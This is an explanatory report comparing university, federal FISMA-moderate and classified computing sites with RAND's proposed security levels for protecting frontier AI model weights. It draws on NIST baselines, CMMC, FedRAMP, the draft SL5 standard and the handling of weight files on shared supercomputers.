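# How university, government and classified computing sites compare with the security levels proposed for frontier AI model weights

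## Model weights, attacker classes and three kinds of computing site

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They are stored in files that any sufficiently large computer can load and run. For a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time), these files carry the value of nearly everything the developer spent on data, engineering and computing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the files avoids the cost of training, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit. RAND considered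 the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these among the controls that a developer loses over any copy someone else has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. That paper concerns weights that a developer publishes on purpose, but the developer loses the same controls over a stolen copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that once weights are available for public download,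 there is no way to roll back every existing copy. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Why a research site might hold a company's weights

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own systems, which shuts out people with good reasons to examine them. Most outside evaluators have only what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which means they send the model questions through an interface and read the answers. White-box access extends to the weights and the model's internal workings. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are currently generally unsuitable for interpretability research, the study of what a model computes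 internally. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but also carries the most serious security risks, because a person who can see the model's internal signals may be able to reconstruct parts of it, possibly even weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from a London defense institute, describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information they need.

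A developer can ease the deadlock by inviting evaluators onto its premises or by giving them a richer interface to a model that stays on its servers. Either way, the developer still hosts the evaluation and controls access. A neutral site would take over that role, and parts of the idea already exist. According to Bau Lab, a research group that works on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), this service hosted by the US National Science Foundation lets researchers probe and alter the internals of a large model without taking custody of the weights. However, NDIF's models have openly published weights, so theft is not a concern. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial with a closed model. The software group OpenMined placed a model from the AI company Anthropic and a secret biology test set from the UK AI Safety Institute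 in a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment, and neither organisation saw the other's material. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a forum proposal, would instead let auditors work with weights in guarded, shielded rooms like those used by intelligence agencies, where visitors hand over their phones on entry.

The clearest example of a research site that holds closed weights is Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The journalist Keating (2026) reported on the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. According to a passage from the article quoted in *Teun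 van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived under armed guard with the weights in locked metal briefcases. By August 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado on a classified network. Scientists at the laboratories use the model as a tool for their own work, which is different from opening it to outside study. A neutral site would have to be open to outsiders, as NDIF is, while keeping the weights secret, as Los Alamos does.

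### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Whether such a site could protect the files depends on who tries to steal them. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them. Each class includes the abilities of those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions, which set a rough ceiling for each class.

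| Class | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2 | One broadly capable specialist | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
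| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major infrastructure and no access; for an insider, sensitive access | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, with skills from hacking to human intelligence and physical operations | One year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
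| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The budget ceiling rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold at the other two steps. OC4 operations are fairly common. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 of them a year. OC3 includes both insiders and crime syndicates. A disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars, but RAND grouped the two because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment.

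A security level describes a system that defeats the attacker class of the same number. RAND's definitions are as follows.

- **SL1:** a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2:** a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks (OC2).
- **SL3:** a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
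- **SL4:** a system that can likely thwart most of the standard operations that leading cyber-capable institutions run (OC4).
- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the top institutions of that kind give the highest priority (OC5).

The wording is weaker for the top level, SL5, which requires a plausible claim where the lower levels say "likely". In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, takes a similar view in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and proposing government-owned data centers that could. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about a narrower design, a site that only runs finished models, and argues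 that builders could start on one with proven technology. Such a site would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, all of which would hinder research.

The whole scale is based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people (31, according to its conclusion), including government and industry security specialists, staff of frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. From the interviews and the literature, it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as reading the signals that equipment leaks), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which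 includes bribery and extortion. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that it had worked in the real world, if several experts described unpublished cases, or if most of those who commented thought it was nascent but likely.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), imagining a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defenses. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are judgments that RAND describes as a "center of mass" of opinion. A safeguard against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. If OC2 scores 1 and OC3 scores 3, for instance, the safeguard first appears at SL3. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND then revised the safeguard lists in further rounds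 with the experts, partly to add layers of protection in case one failed.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A finding that a site falls short of SL2 is therefore better supported than any finding about SL4.

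RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker that a system can usually stop, and gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates are the minimum needed to reach that level. RAND writes that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A site could carry out every measure on the list and still lose the weights through a forgotten, less secure copy, while another could stop the same attackers by somewhat different means. Heavy spending against one category of attack also does not make up for a gap in another.

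RAND also designed the benchmarks for AI companies. One of the five settings it considered, on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model, is close to a research site. Two of its assumptions fit research sites less well. It assumed that a model must be available online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate it, but a research site could do without constant availability. It also expected the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, to make copying them easier to notice or prevent, but supercomputers routinely move terabytes of data.

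The scale is still in use, with the same attacker classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the levels WSL1 to WSL5 when they apply to weights, to distinguish them from a parallel set of levels for research know-how.

### University, government and classified sites

Three kinds of site already run large computers for research, and any of them might seem a natural home for weights. (HPC, in the table, stands for high-performance computing, the field's own name for supercomputing.)

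| | University HPC center | FISMA-moderate system | Classified facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shared computing for academic research | Unclassified work of a federal agency | Work with secret or top-secret information |
| Users | Many research groups, including students and outside collaborators | Agency staff and contractors; at some laboratories, visiting scientists | Cleared staff who need the information for their work |
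| Who accepts the risk | The university | A federal official who authorizes the system to operate | A government official who accredits the site or system |
| Governing rules | University policy and grant terms, with contracts and statutes for sensitive data | FISMA, the federal information security law, and the standards under it | Classification rules and separate national security standards |

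The three kinds of site overlap. "FISMA-moderate" is a rating of a system rather than a type of building, so a national laboratory can have several such systems, and a contractor can run one for an agency. A university center can mostly set its own rules until it receives sensitive data. If it holds health records, federal privacy law applies. If it holds controlled unclassified information from the Defense Department, which is not secret but must be protected, it must generally follow SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also writes the security standards for civilian federal systems, and universities may choose to adopt its other guidance.

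### The four zones of a supercomputer

The machines at the three kinds of site have much in common. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), NIST guide SP 800-223, divides a typical supercomputer into four zones. Staff of Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories and of three universities helped write the guide, so it draws on experience with both open and classified work. It is conceptual and sets no requirements, and individual machines depart from it.

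A researcher enters through the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. It contains login nodes (a node is one computer within the larger machine), web portals and nodes for moving data in and out. The researcher submits a job, and a scheduler in the management zone determines when and where it runs. Administrators also use this zone to configure nodes, manage accounts and collect logs, and ordinary users cannot access it directly. The job runs in the computing zone, where a very fast internal network lets anything from a few nodes to tens of thousands work as one machine. Many of these nodes have the graphics processors that AI requires. The job reads its input from the data storage zone and writes its results there. That zone's main file systems serve many nodes at once, at up to terabytes per second.

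Model weights would be kept in the storage zone and, whenever the model ran, also in the memory of the computing nodes, both of which are shared. Most supercomputers serve several projects and groups of users, whose security needs may differ, and Guo and colleagues warn that file permissions and the operating system are often the only barriers between one user and another. An attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine is therefore past some of the defences around the weights. Depending on the configuration, someone who gains administrator rights on a single computing node may hold them on every system within the zones. A rogue machine that attaches to the file system controls all the data in it. Performance also limits the remedies, because users accept security measures only to the extent that these do not slow their research.

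### Impact ratings and classification

Federal security rules are made up of controls, which are individual safeguards with codes, such as PS-3 for personnel screening. NIST's main catalog of controls is SP 800-53. No system needs every control in the catalog, so NIST selects a set, called a baseline, for systems at each impact level. An overlay adds to or adjusts a baseline for one kind of system, such as a supercomputer.

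Impact means the harm that a security failure would do. Under the NIST standard FIPS 199, an agency rates the impact of three kinds of failure: someone discloses the information, someone alters or destroys it, or people who need it cannot get it. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The system as a whole gets the highest rating given to any of the three kinds of failure. An archive of weather measurements might hold nothing secret and still be rated moderate, because tampering would seriously damage the forecasts that depend on it.

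These ratings describe how much harm a breach would do, while RAND's levels describe which attackers a system could stop. A rating also depends on what the system holds, so an agency that put weights on a moderate system would have to re-rate it as high if theft of the weights could do catastrophic harm.

Classification is a separate regime, not a fourth level above high. The government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret according to the damage that disclosure would do to national security, and a separate statute covers nuclear weapons data. Computers that process such information are national security systems. NIST's standards apply to them only if the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve, as the notice at the front of the guide by Guo and colleagues states. Those officials borrow heavily from the NIST catalog, so the same control codes appear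 in both regimes, but the rules on clearances, separate networks and secure rooms come from other sources.

Some national laboratories run both open and classified machines, and a machine can switch between the two. According to Keating's article, Venado first served a wide range of scientific research and then moved to a secure network so that staff could use it for weapons work. Knowing that a national laboratory holds a set of weights therefore reveals rather little about their protection unless one also knows which machine they are on.

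The comparison of the three kinds of site relies mainly on US rules, including FISMA, the NIST catalog and the classification rules. It applies only partly to centers elsewhere, such as those behind the European Deep Inference Fabric, the counterpart to NDIF.

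## Where compliance standards fall on the weight-security scale

RAND's levels describe which attackers a site could stop, something research sites can rarely specify. Sites can usually name the security standards they follow, however, and RAND's benchmarks include a few existing US government standards, so the two can be partly compared. At SL3, a site should carry out the measures in NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent and, in future, those in Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Defense Department scheme for contractors. At SL4, it should comply with FedRAMP High, a demanding set of federal requirements for cloud services that handle unclassified data. At SL5, it should give the weights protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI, meaning top secret information and the sensitive compartmented information that only specially approved people may see.

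A site needs more than SP 800-171 compliance to reach SL3, because each standard is only one of many measures at its level. In RAND's overview, SL3 adds about 40 measures to those of SL1 and SL2. SP 800-171 compliance is one, and others include an insider threat program, attack exercises by an elite outside team, and software that lets people use the weights but makes copying them harder. FedRAMP High is one of about 40 additions at SL4, and TS/SCI-equivalent protection is one of 17 at SL5. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

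SP 800-171 covers more than most entries in the SL3 benchmark. The edition that defense contracts use contains 110 requirements, many of which repeat measures from SL1 and SL2, such as multifactor authentication. A site needs SP 800-171 or an equivalent to meet the benchmark, but a site that complies may still be far from SL3.

RAND also ties its first four levels to the stages of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The model grades how far an organization checks every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside its network. SL1 corresponds to the lowest stage and SL4 to the highest, so the model follows RAND's scale more closely than the compliance standards do. However, it does not cover guards or clearances, and no site has to reach a particular stage just because it is a university, government or classified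 site.

### The attacker behind the moderate baseline

Several of the standards are derived from the moderate baseline, the set of controls that a FISMA-moderate system starts with. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, sets out the low, moderate and high baselines, which are mandatory for federal systems outside national security.

NIST lists the working assumptions behind all three baselines. It had in mind a general-purpose system on a network, with many users, some of whom may not see one another's information. The data stay useful for days or weeks at least, and the organization has the structure and resources to carry out the controls. A shared research computer fits most of this description. NIST then names five conditions that the baselines do not address:

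- insider threats
- advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled and well-funded attackers, often working for states, who stay hidden in a network for long periods
- classified information
- information that needs specialized protection under a law, directive, regulation or policy
- communication between systems in different security domains

NIST expects a system to need additional controls where any of the five applies. The exclusions apply to both the moderate and high baselines. NIST adds controls to the high baseline because a failure would do more harm, but it does not assume a more capable attacker.

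In RAND's classes, these exclusions remove the insiders in OC3 and most of the state operations in OC4 and OC5, leaving OC1, OC2 and the criminal groups in OC3. RAND's SL2 also leaves insiders out of its threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The moderate baseline is therefore closest to SL2 in the attackers it assumes. This is an inference from two documents with different purposes, and a particular moderate system could be more or less secure than its baseline.

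One reason is tailoring, in which an organization adapts a baseline to its own system. According to NIST, the organization may drop controls that do not apply, replace some with compensating controls, add others, and set the values that many controls leave open, such as how often to repeat a check. It may consider cost, schedule and performance, but it may not remove controls arbitrarily, and NIST expects it to record a risk-based reason that a responsible official approves. Two systems with the same moderate rating can still end up with noticeably different protection. The label "FISMA-moderate" identifies only the baseline a system started from, so readers need its security plan to find out which controls it ended up with.

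### From contractor data to secret clouds

SP 800-171 extends the moderate baseline to organizations outside the federal government that hold controlled unclassified information, such as a university with a Defense Department contract. *NIST SP 800-53B*, a guide from the security vendor Petronella, describes SP 800-171's requirements as derived directly from that baseline. NIST left out controls that only a federal agency could carry out and those that have little to do with confidentiality. These omissions do little harm for weights, because theft is a failure of confidentiality. It matters more that SP 800-171 keeps the baseline's assumptions about the attacker. A standard derived from the moderate baseline has no special provision against spies or a determined insider unless somebody adds it.

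The Defense Department uses CMMC to check that contractors do what SP 800-171 requires. Level 2 covers the same 110 requirements, and either the contractor or an accredited outside firm does the assessment, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from another NIST document, SP 800-172, including threat hunting (a search for intruders already past the defenses) and penetration testing, and government assessors check them. NIST wrote SP 800-172 to defend against APTs, so CMMC Level 3 is the only unclassified standard on RAND's list designed with attackers resembling OC4 in mind. Yet RAND puts it at SL3, a level below FedRAMP High. RAND listed it as a future measure because it was not in force in mid-2024. The Defense Department's rule took effect that December, and the department began to write CMMC terms into new contracts in November 2025.

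FedRAMP is the program through which the government authorizes cloud services for federal agencies. Its High baseline adds requirements to NIST's high baseline and is meant for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm, such as law enforcement and emergency service records. As with NIST's baselines, the potential harm determines how strict the requirements are. RAND nonetheless lists FedRAMP High at SL4, the level that should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. This makes sense only if FedRAMP High is a minimum requirement for SL4. A company that cannot comply with it is unlikely to keep out an intelligence agency, but compliance is weak evidence that a company can. A university or laboratory that runs its own supercomputer would not normally seek FedRAMP authorization, and the nearest comparison is a federal system that follows NIST's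 high baseline.

CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems, is the corresponding document for national security systems. Unlike NIST, it keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate, so a system can have strict controls on secrecy and lighter ones on uptime. That would suit a research site that holds model weights, because it can tolerate an outage far better than a leak.

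Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold information classified up to secret. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, says that IL6 incorporates FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 and other frameworks. IL6 stops at secret, so it does not meet RAND's SL5 entry, which refers to TS/SCI. No single document corresponds to that entry, because TS/SCI protection combines clearances, separate networks, accredited rooms and rules on who may learn what.

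| Standard | What it covers | Relation to the moderate baseline | Place in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate baseline (SP 800-53B) | Federal systems whose failure would do serious harm | The baseline itself | Not named; closest to SL2 by assumed attacker |
| SP 800-171 | Controlled unclassified information outside federal systems | Drawn from it, for confidentiality | One entry at SL3 |
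| CMMC Level 2 | The same information, at defense contractors | Same requirements as SP 800-171, with an assessment | Not named, but satisfies the SP 800-171 entry |
| CMMC Level 3 | Defense information that APTs are likely to target | SP 800-171 plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | One entry at SL3, as a future measure |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services with high-impact unclassified data | Built on NIST's larger high baseline | One entry at SL4 |
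| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems | Separate selections from the same catalog | Not named |
| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services with information up to secret | FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 and other frameworks | Not named |
| TS/SCI protection | The most restricted intelligence | Same catalog, plus rules on people and rooms | One entry at SL5 |

The two standards most common at research sites are the moderate baseline and SP 800-171. Because SP 800-171 is derived from the moderate baseline, a FISMA-moderate system could reasonably qualify under the "or equivalent" wording in RAND's SL3.

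### What SP 800-234 changes for supercomputers

Some controls in the moderate baseline are a poor fit for supercomputers or would slow them down. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234), released on May 4, 2026, keeps that baseline as its foundation and tailors 60 controls to these machines with extra guidance or explanation. Guo, Licata and colleagues, who wrote the overlay, come from NIST, NASA, the Defense Department's supercomputing program, several national laboratories, two universities and a state supercomputing center.

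The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) lists all 287 controls of the moderate baseline and adds one more, AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user may have open at once. It gives guidance for either the whole machine or one of its four zones, because the zones face different threats and have different performance needs. Login nodes and computing nodes can therefore have different rules.

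The draft overlay focuses mostly on the daily running of the machine. Access control accounts for 14 of the tailored controls and configuration management for 10. The draft tailors no personnel or acquisition controls, and the only two physical controls it tailors concern emergency power and water damage. A supercomputer that follows the overlay therefore stays at about the moderate baseline for screening staff, keeping out physical intruders and buying trustworthy hardware.

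NIST gives the protection of AI models as one reason to secure supercomputers, so it plainly expected such machines to hold valuable models. However, it did not change the assumed attacker. The overlay makes it more practical for a center to apply the moderate controls without losing speed, and a center that had waived some of them on performance grounds may now have less justification for doing so. The gain is mostly within the range of SL2. Guo and colleagues also note in the draft that a machine shared by separate customers may need a further overlay. A supercomputer that ran one company's weights beside the jobs of unrelated research groups would roughly fit that description.

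### The draft SL5 standard

While SP 800-234 adapts an existing baseline to supercomputers, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, started from the top of RAND's scale. Its core team of engineers and strategists leads a technical group of about 100 people from AI companies, government and data center operators, and a second group of industry leaders gives advice. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

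Version 0.1 of the task force's standard came out in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. It has no legal force, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine it significantly. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though being named does not imply endorsement of everything in the document.

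The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, partly because high-security organizations already use that catalog. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's text and add SL5 guidance, fill in the blanks NIST leaves, or both. This shows an organization what it would have to do beyond its current practice. The catalog has no direct counterpart to construction rules for secure rooms, so the draft covers them in a separate chapter that borrows from ICD 705, the intelligence community's directive for SCIFs, which are used for top-secret work. Later versions are to build on IL6, a framework for secret information, and show how each SL5 requirement relates to it.

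Parts of the draft suit research sites poorly. Its main intended user is an AI company close to automating its own research. The draft also covers more than RAND's levels do, protecting AI research secrets, the data going into models and the outputs coming out against sabotage as well as theft. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager may accredit its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A classified facility already has a government accreditor, so on this point it goes further than the draft requires.

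### How many of the SL5 controls are in NIST's baselines

The SL5 draft uses NIST's codes, so we can count how many of its 43 controls a federal system would already have. The table groups these controls by family. A number in parentheses after a control's code marks an enhancement, which strengthens or extends that control.

| Control family | In the moderate baseline | Added by the high baseline | In neither |
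|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC) | AC-4 | – | AC-3(2), AC-4(9), AC-4(15) |
| Configuration management (CM) | CM-7(5) | – | – |
| Identification and authentication (IA) | IA-3 | – | – |
| Physical and environmental protection (PE) | – | – | PE-2(3), PE-3(8), PE-19(1) |
| Program management (PM) | – | – | PM-12 |
| Personnel security (PS) | PS-2, PS-3, PS-6 | – | – |
| System and services acquisition (SA) | SA-4, SA-11 | SA-17, SA-21 | SA-20 |
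| Supply chain risk management (SR) | SR-6, SR-10, SR-11 | SR-9, SR-9(1) | SR-3(1), SR-3(3), SR-5(2), SR-13 |
| System and communications protection (SC) | SC-7, SC-8(1), SC-13 | SC-7(21) | SC-7(10), SC-8(5), SC-15(3), SC-28(3), SC-29, SC-32, SC-49 |
| System and information integrity (SI) | SI-3 | SI-7(15) | SI-3(10), SI-7(9), SI-7(10) |
| **Total** | **15** | **6** | **22** |

A FISMA-moderate system shares 15 of the draft's 43 codes, about a third, and a high system shares 21, just under half. The moderate classification is firm for 31 of the 43 codes, because the list of moderate controls in the draft supercomputer overlay includes 12 of them and omits the other 19. The moderate column is provisional for the SR and SI-7 codes, and so is the division between the two right-hand columns.

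Two codes in the last column are there for reasons unrelated to strictness. PM-12, the insider threat program, belongs to a family that NIST keeps out of the three baselines because an organization runs such a program once for all its systems. An agency that follows the moderate baseline may still have one, and an executive order requires one wherever an organization handles classified information. SR-13, an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk, not from the SP 800-53 catalog. That leaves 20 controls that NIST included in its catalog but assigned to no baseline.

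The moderate baseline includes 13 of the SL5 draft's 22 base controls but only two of its 21 enhancements. A moderate system has therefore usually done something about the subjects the draft covers, such as screening staff, guarding the network boundary and assessing suppliers, but it seldom has the stronger versions. No physical control in the draft is in either baseline, and seven of the 11 in the communications family are in neither. The draft supercomputer overlay does little to narrow this gap, as it tailors only four of the 12 shared codes that are certain: AC-4, CM-7(5), SC-8(1) and SI-3.

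A complete SL5 standard would include many more controls that a moderate system already has than these 43 requirements do. Thiergart and colleagues picked requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, custom hardware and programs for vetting staff, which a company cannot add quickly. They state that SL5 also needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. The draft leaves controls such as multifactor authentication and better logs for later because a site can usually introduce them within months.

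Shared codes have the opposite effect, because the same code can cover two very different requirements. SC-7, boundary protection, is in both the moderate baseline and the SL5 draft. NIST's version allows connections to external networks through managed interfaces such as firewalls, while the SL5 draft prohibits external connections altogether. A university that puts its supercomputer behind a well-configured firewall could therefore satisfy NIST's SC-7 but fall far short of the draft's. For PS-3, personnel screening, NIST lets the organization decide much of how thorough a check should be, whereas the draft requires a disclosure form modeled on the government's form for security clearances, with interviews for the most sensitive posts. All 15 shared codes need a comparison of this kind before anyone counts them as met.

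The tally is also a poor guide to classified facilities. Several of the 22 controls outside NIST's baselines are routine at classified sites, including protected lines for national security information and the limits on electronic emissions known as TEMPEST. Thiergart and colleagues note that CNSSI 1253 also requires a check of startup software on every component that supports one. The catalog's control for this check, SI-7(9), is in neither of NIST's baselines. A classified site would therefore already have more of the 43 than a federal system at the high baseline. How many more depends on the site's accreditation documents, which are rarely public.

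### A site's weakest area

A site may follow one standard for its network, another for its staff and none for its hardware suppliers, so an overall level requires some way of combining them. RAND provides no formula, but its warning that spending in one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another points to one. Attacks from separate categories can often serve as independent paths to the weights, and an attacker needs only one path. The natural reading is that a site's level is roughly the lowest it reaches in any area:

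overall level ≈ min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the highest class of attacker that the site would stop in area i. A laboratory that could stop OC5 attackers at its doors and OC4 attackers on its network, but only OC2 attackers among its own staff, would be at about SL2 under this rule. Better physical security would not raise its level.

The wording of RAND's benchmarks supports the rule, since each level first requires an organization to have implemented all controls from the levels below. A site that skipped an SL2 measure would formally miss the SL4 benchmark too. However, a weak area counts against a site at a given level only if the attackers that level is meant to stop could exploit it. A site with no defense against the eight attack vectors that RAND considers feasible only for OC4 or OC5 could still be at SL3.

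The obvious objection is that compensating controls can make up for weakness elsewhere. Federal practice accepts this, since NIST lets an organization replace a baseline control with a different one. RAND also allows other ways to reach the same end, and the SL5 draft contains several such trades. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations, partly because they doubt that a private company can vet its staff as well as a government can. They also want hardware that limits how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights, so that theft over that connection would be impractically slow even if nobody noticed it.

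These trades are compatible with RAND's rule as long as the substitute blocks the same attack. The cap on data flow can make up for weak network monitoring, but it doesn't stop a guard from carrying out a drive. RAND's rule concerns categories of attack, while site comparisons normally use areas of control, such as monitoring or physical security. One control can work against several categories of attack, as network isolation does when it shields unpatched software from remote intruders. A low mark in one area of control should therefore lower a site's level only if it leaves open an attack that no other control blocks. With that change, the rule still holds despite the objection, but it is harder to apply because assessors have to trace the attack instead of taking the lowest mark.

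Even then, the rule can underrate or overrate a site's security. Most thefts require several steps, and RAND counted an attack as successful even if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. Its benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure need not expose the weights. A site with such layers may be safer than its weakest area suggests. But a capable attacker can combine small weaknesses from several areas, none sufficient alone, and then the site is less safe than its lowest mark suggests.

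A more basic difficulty is that the definitions of the levels become unreliable near the top of the scale. At SL3, the experts disagreed only over whether to set the level slightly higher or lower and whether to add or remove a few measures. Their disagreement over SL4 and SL5 was conceptual and included whether those levels need anything beyond the SL3 measures.

RAND's experts disagreed about measures that a research site would have to decide on. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorized access drops sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered limits on how fast a system with access to the weights can send out data extremely useful, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. In general, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those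 that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. These losses would affect a university supercomputing center more than most sites, because its purpose is to serve many outside researchers.

Across the security levels, many experts independently stressed the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations. Many also named confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated from the host machine while in use, as the next strategic step. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

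RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong in a benchmark than about which ones contribute most to security. This is the most awkward finding for the weakest-area rule, because if the most important measures are uncertain, so is which gap sets a site's level. The experts' estimates of what attackers can do also varied most for physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, human intelligence and unusual routes such as leaked signals, and much less for ordinary hacking. Classified facilities differ most from university and government sites in several of those disputed areas, so their largest leads are the hardest to express as a level.

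## Network isolation and access to the weights

To steal weights over a network, an attacker has to read the file and then send it out of the site. Legitimate users at an ordinary university computing center read and send out files just as large every day.

### The path of a weight file through a university center

If a research group brings a 2-terabyte weight file to a university supercomputer of the kind SP 800-223 (Guo et al.) describes, the file first reaches a data transfer node in the access zone. The researcher who sent the file and the center's administrators can read it there. Some transfer nodes also let users attach the center's storage to their own computers, so remote files look like local ones. This is convenient, but it extends the storage system to machines the center does not control.

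The transfer node writes the file to the parallel file system, which spreads data over many servers so that many nodes can read it at once. Before a program opens the file, the node's operating system checks its permissions. If the owner has shared the file with the research group, every member can copy it, and a mistaken setting could open it to everyone with an account. Centers can encrypt the whole file system, but Guo and colleagues point out that this does not separate one user from another. Using a different key for each user or group would do that, and would keep even administrators from reading the stored file. A job still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption stops protecting them on the compute node unless the hardware supports confidential computing.

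By the end of a project, copies of the weights may also exist in several places with different permissions. Some centers delete files that reach a certain age from the fast file system, so researchers move what they want to keep to campaign storage, which holds data for years, or to an archive, which holds it for decades. Many centers do not back up user data by default, so careful researchers keep another copy elsewhere. Just before a job starts, a cache called a burst buffer may copy the weights to faster storage, either inside the compute node or on a machine that several nodes share.

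The job then loads the weights into the memory of one or more compute nodes and their graphics processors. Other users' jobs may run on the same nodes, at the same time or afterwards. According to Guo and colleagues, a finished job can leave data in memory and in the processors. They recommend that centers reset the processors or reboot the nodes between jobs, although centers must balance this against keeping the machine busy. Nodes may also read each other's memory directly over the fast internal network. These transfers can bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the protections it enforces.

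The researcher controls all this from a login node shared with many other people. Users can see the commands others run and the jobs they submit, and may be able to use network ports others have opened. The login node also gives access to the stored data, so anyone who takes over the researcher's account there can read the weights without attacking anything else. Multifactor authentication makes such a takeover harder, but it doesn't stop a group member who already has permission to read the weights.

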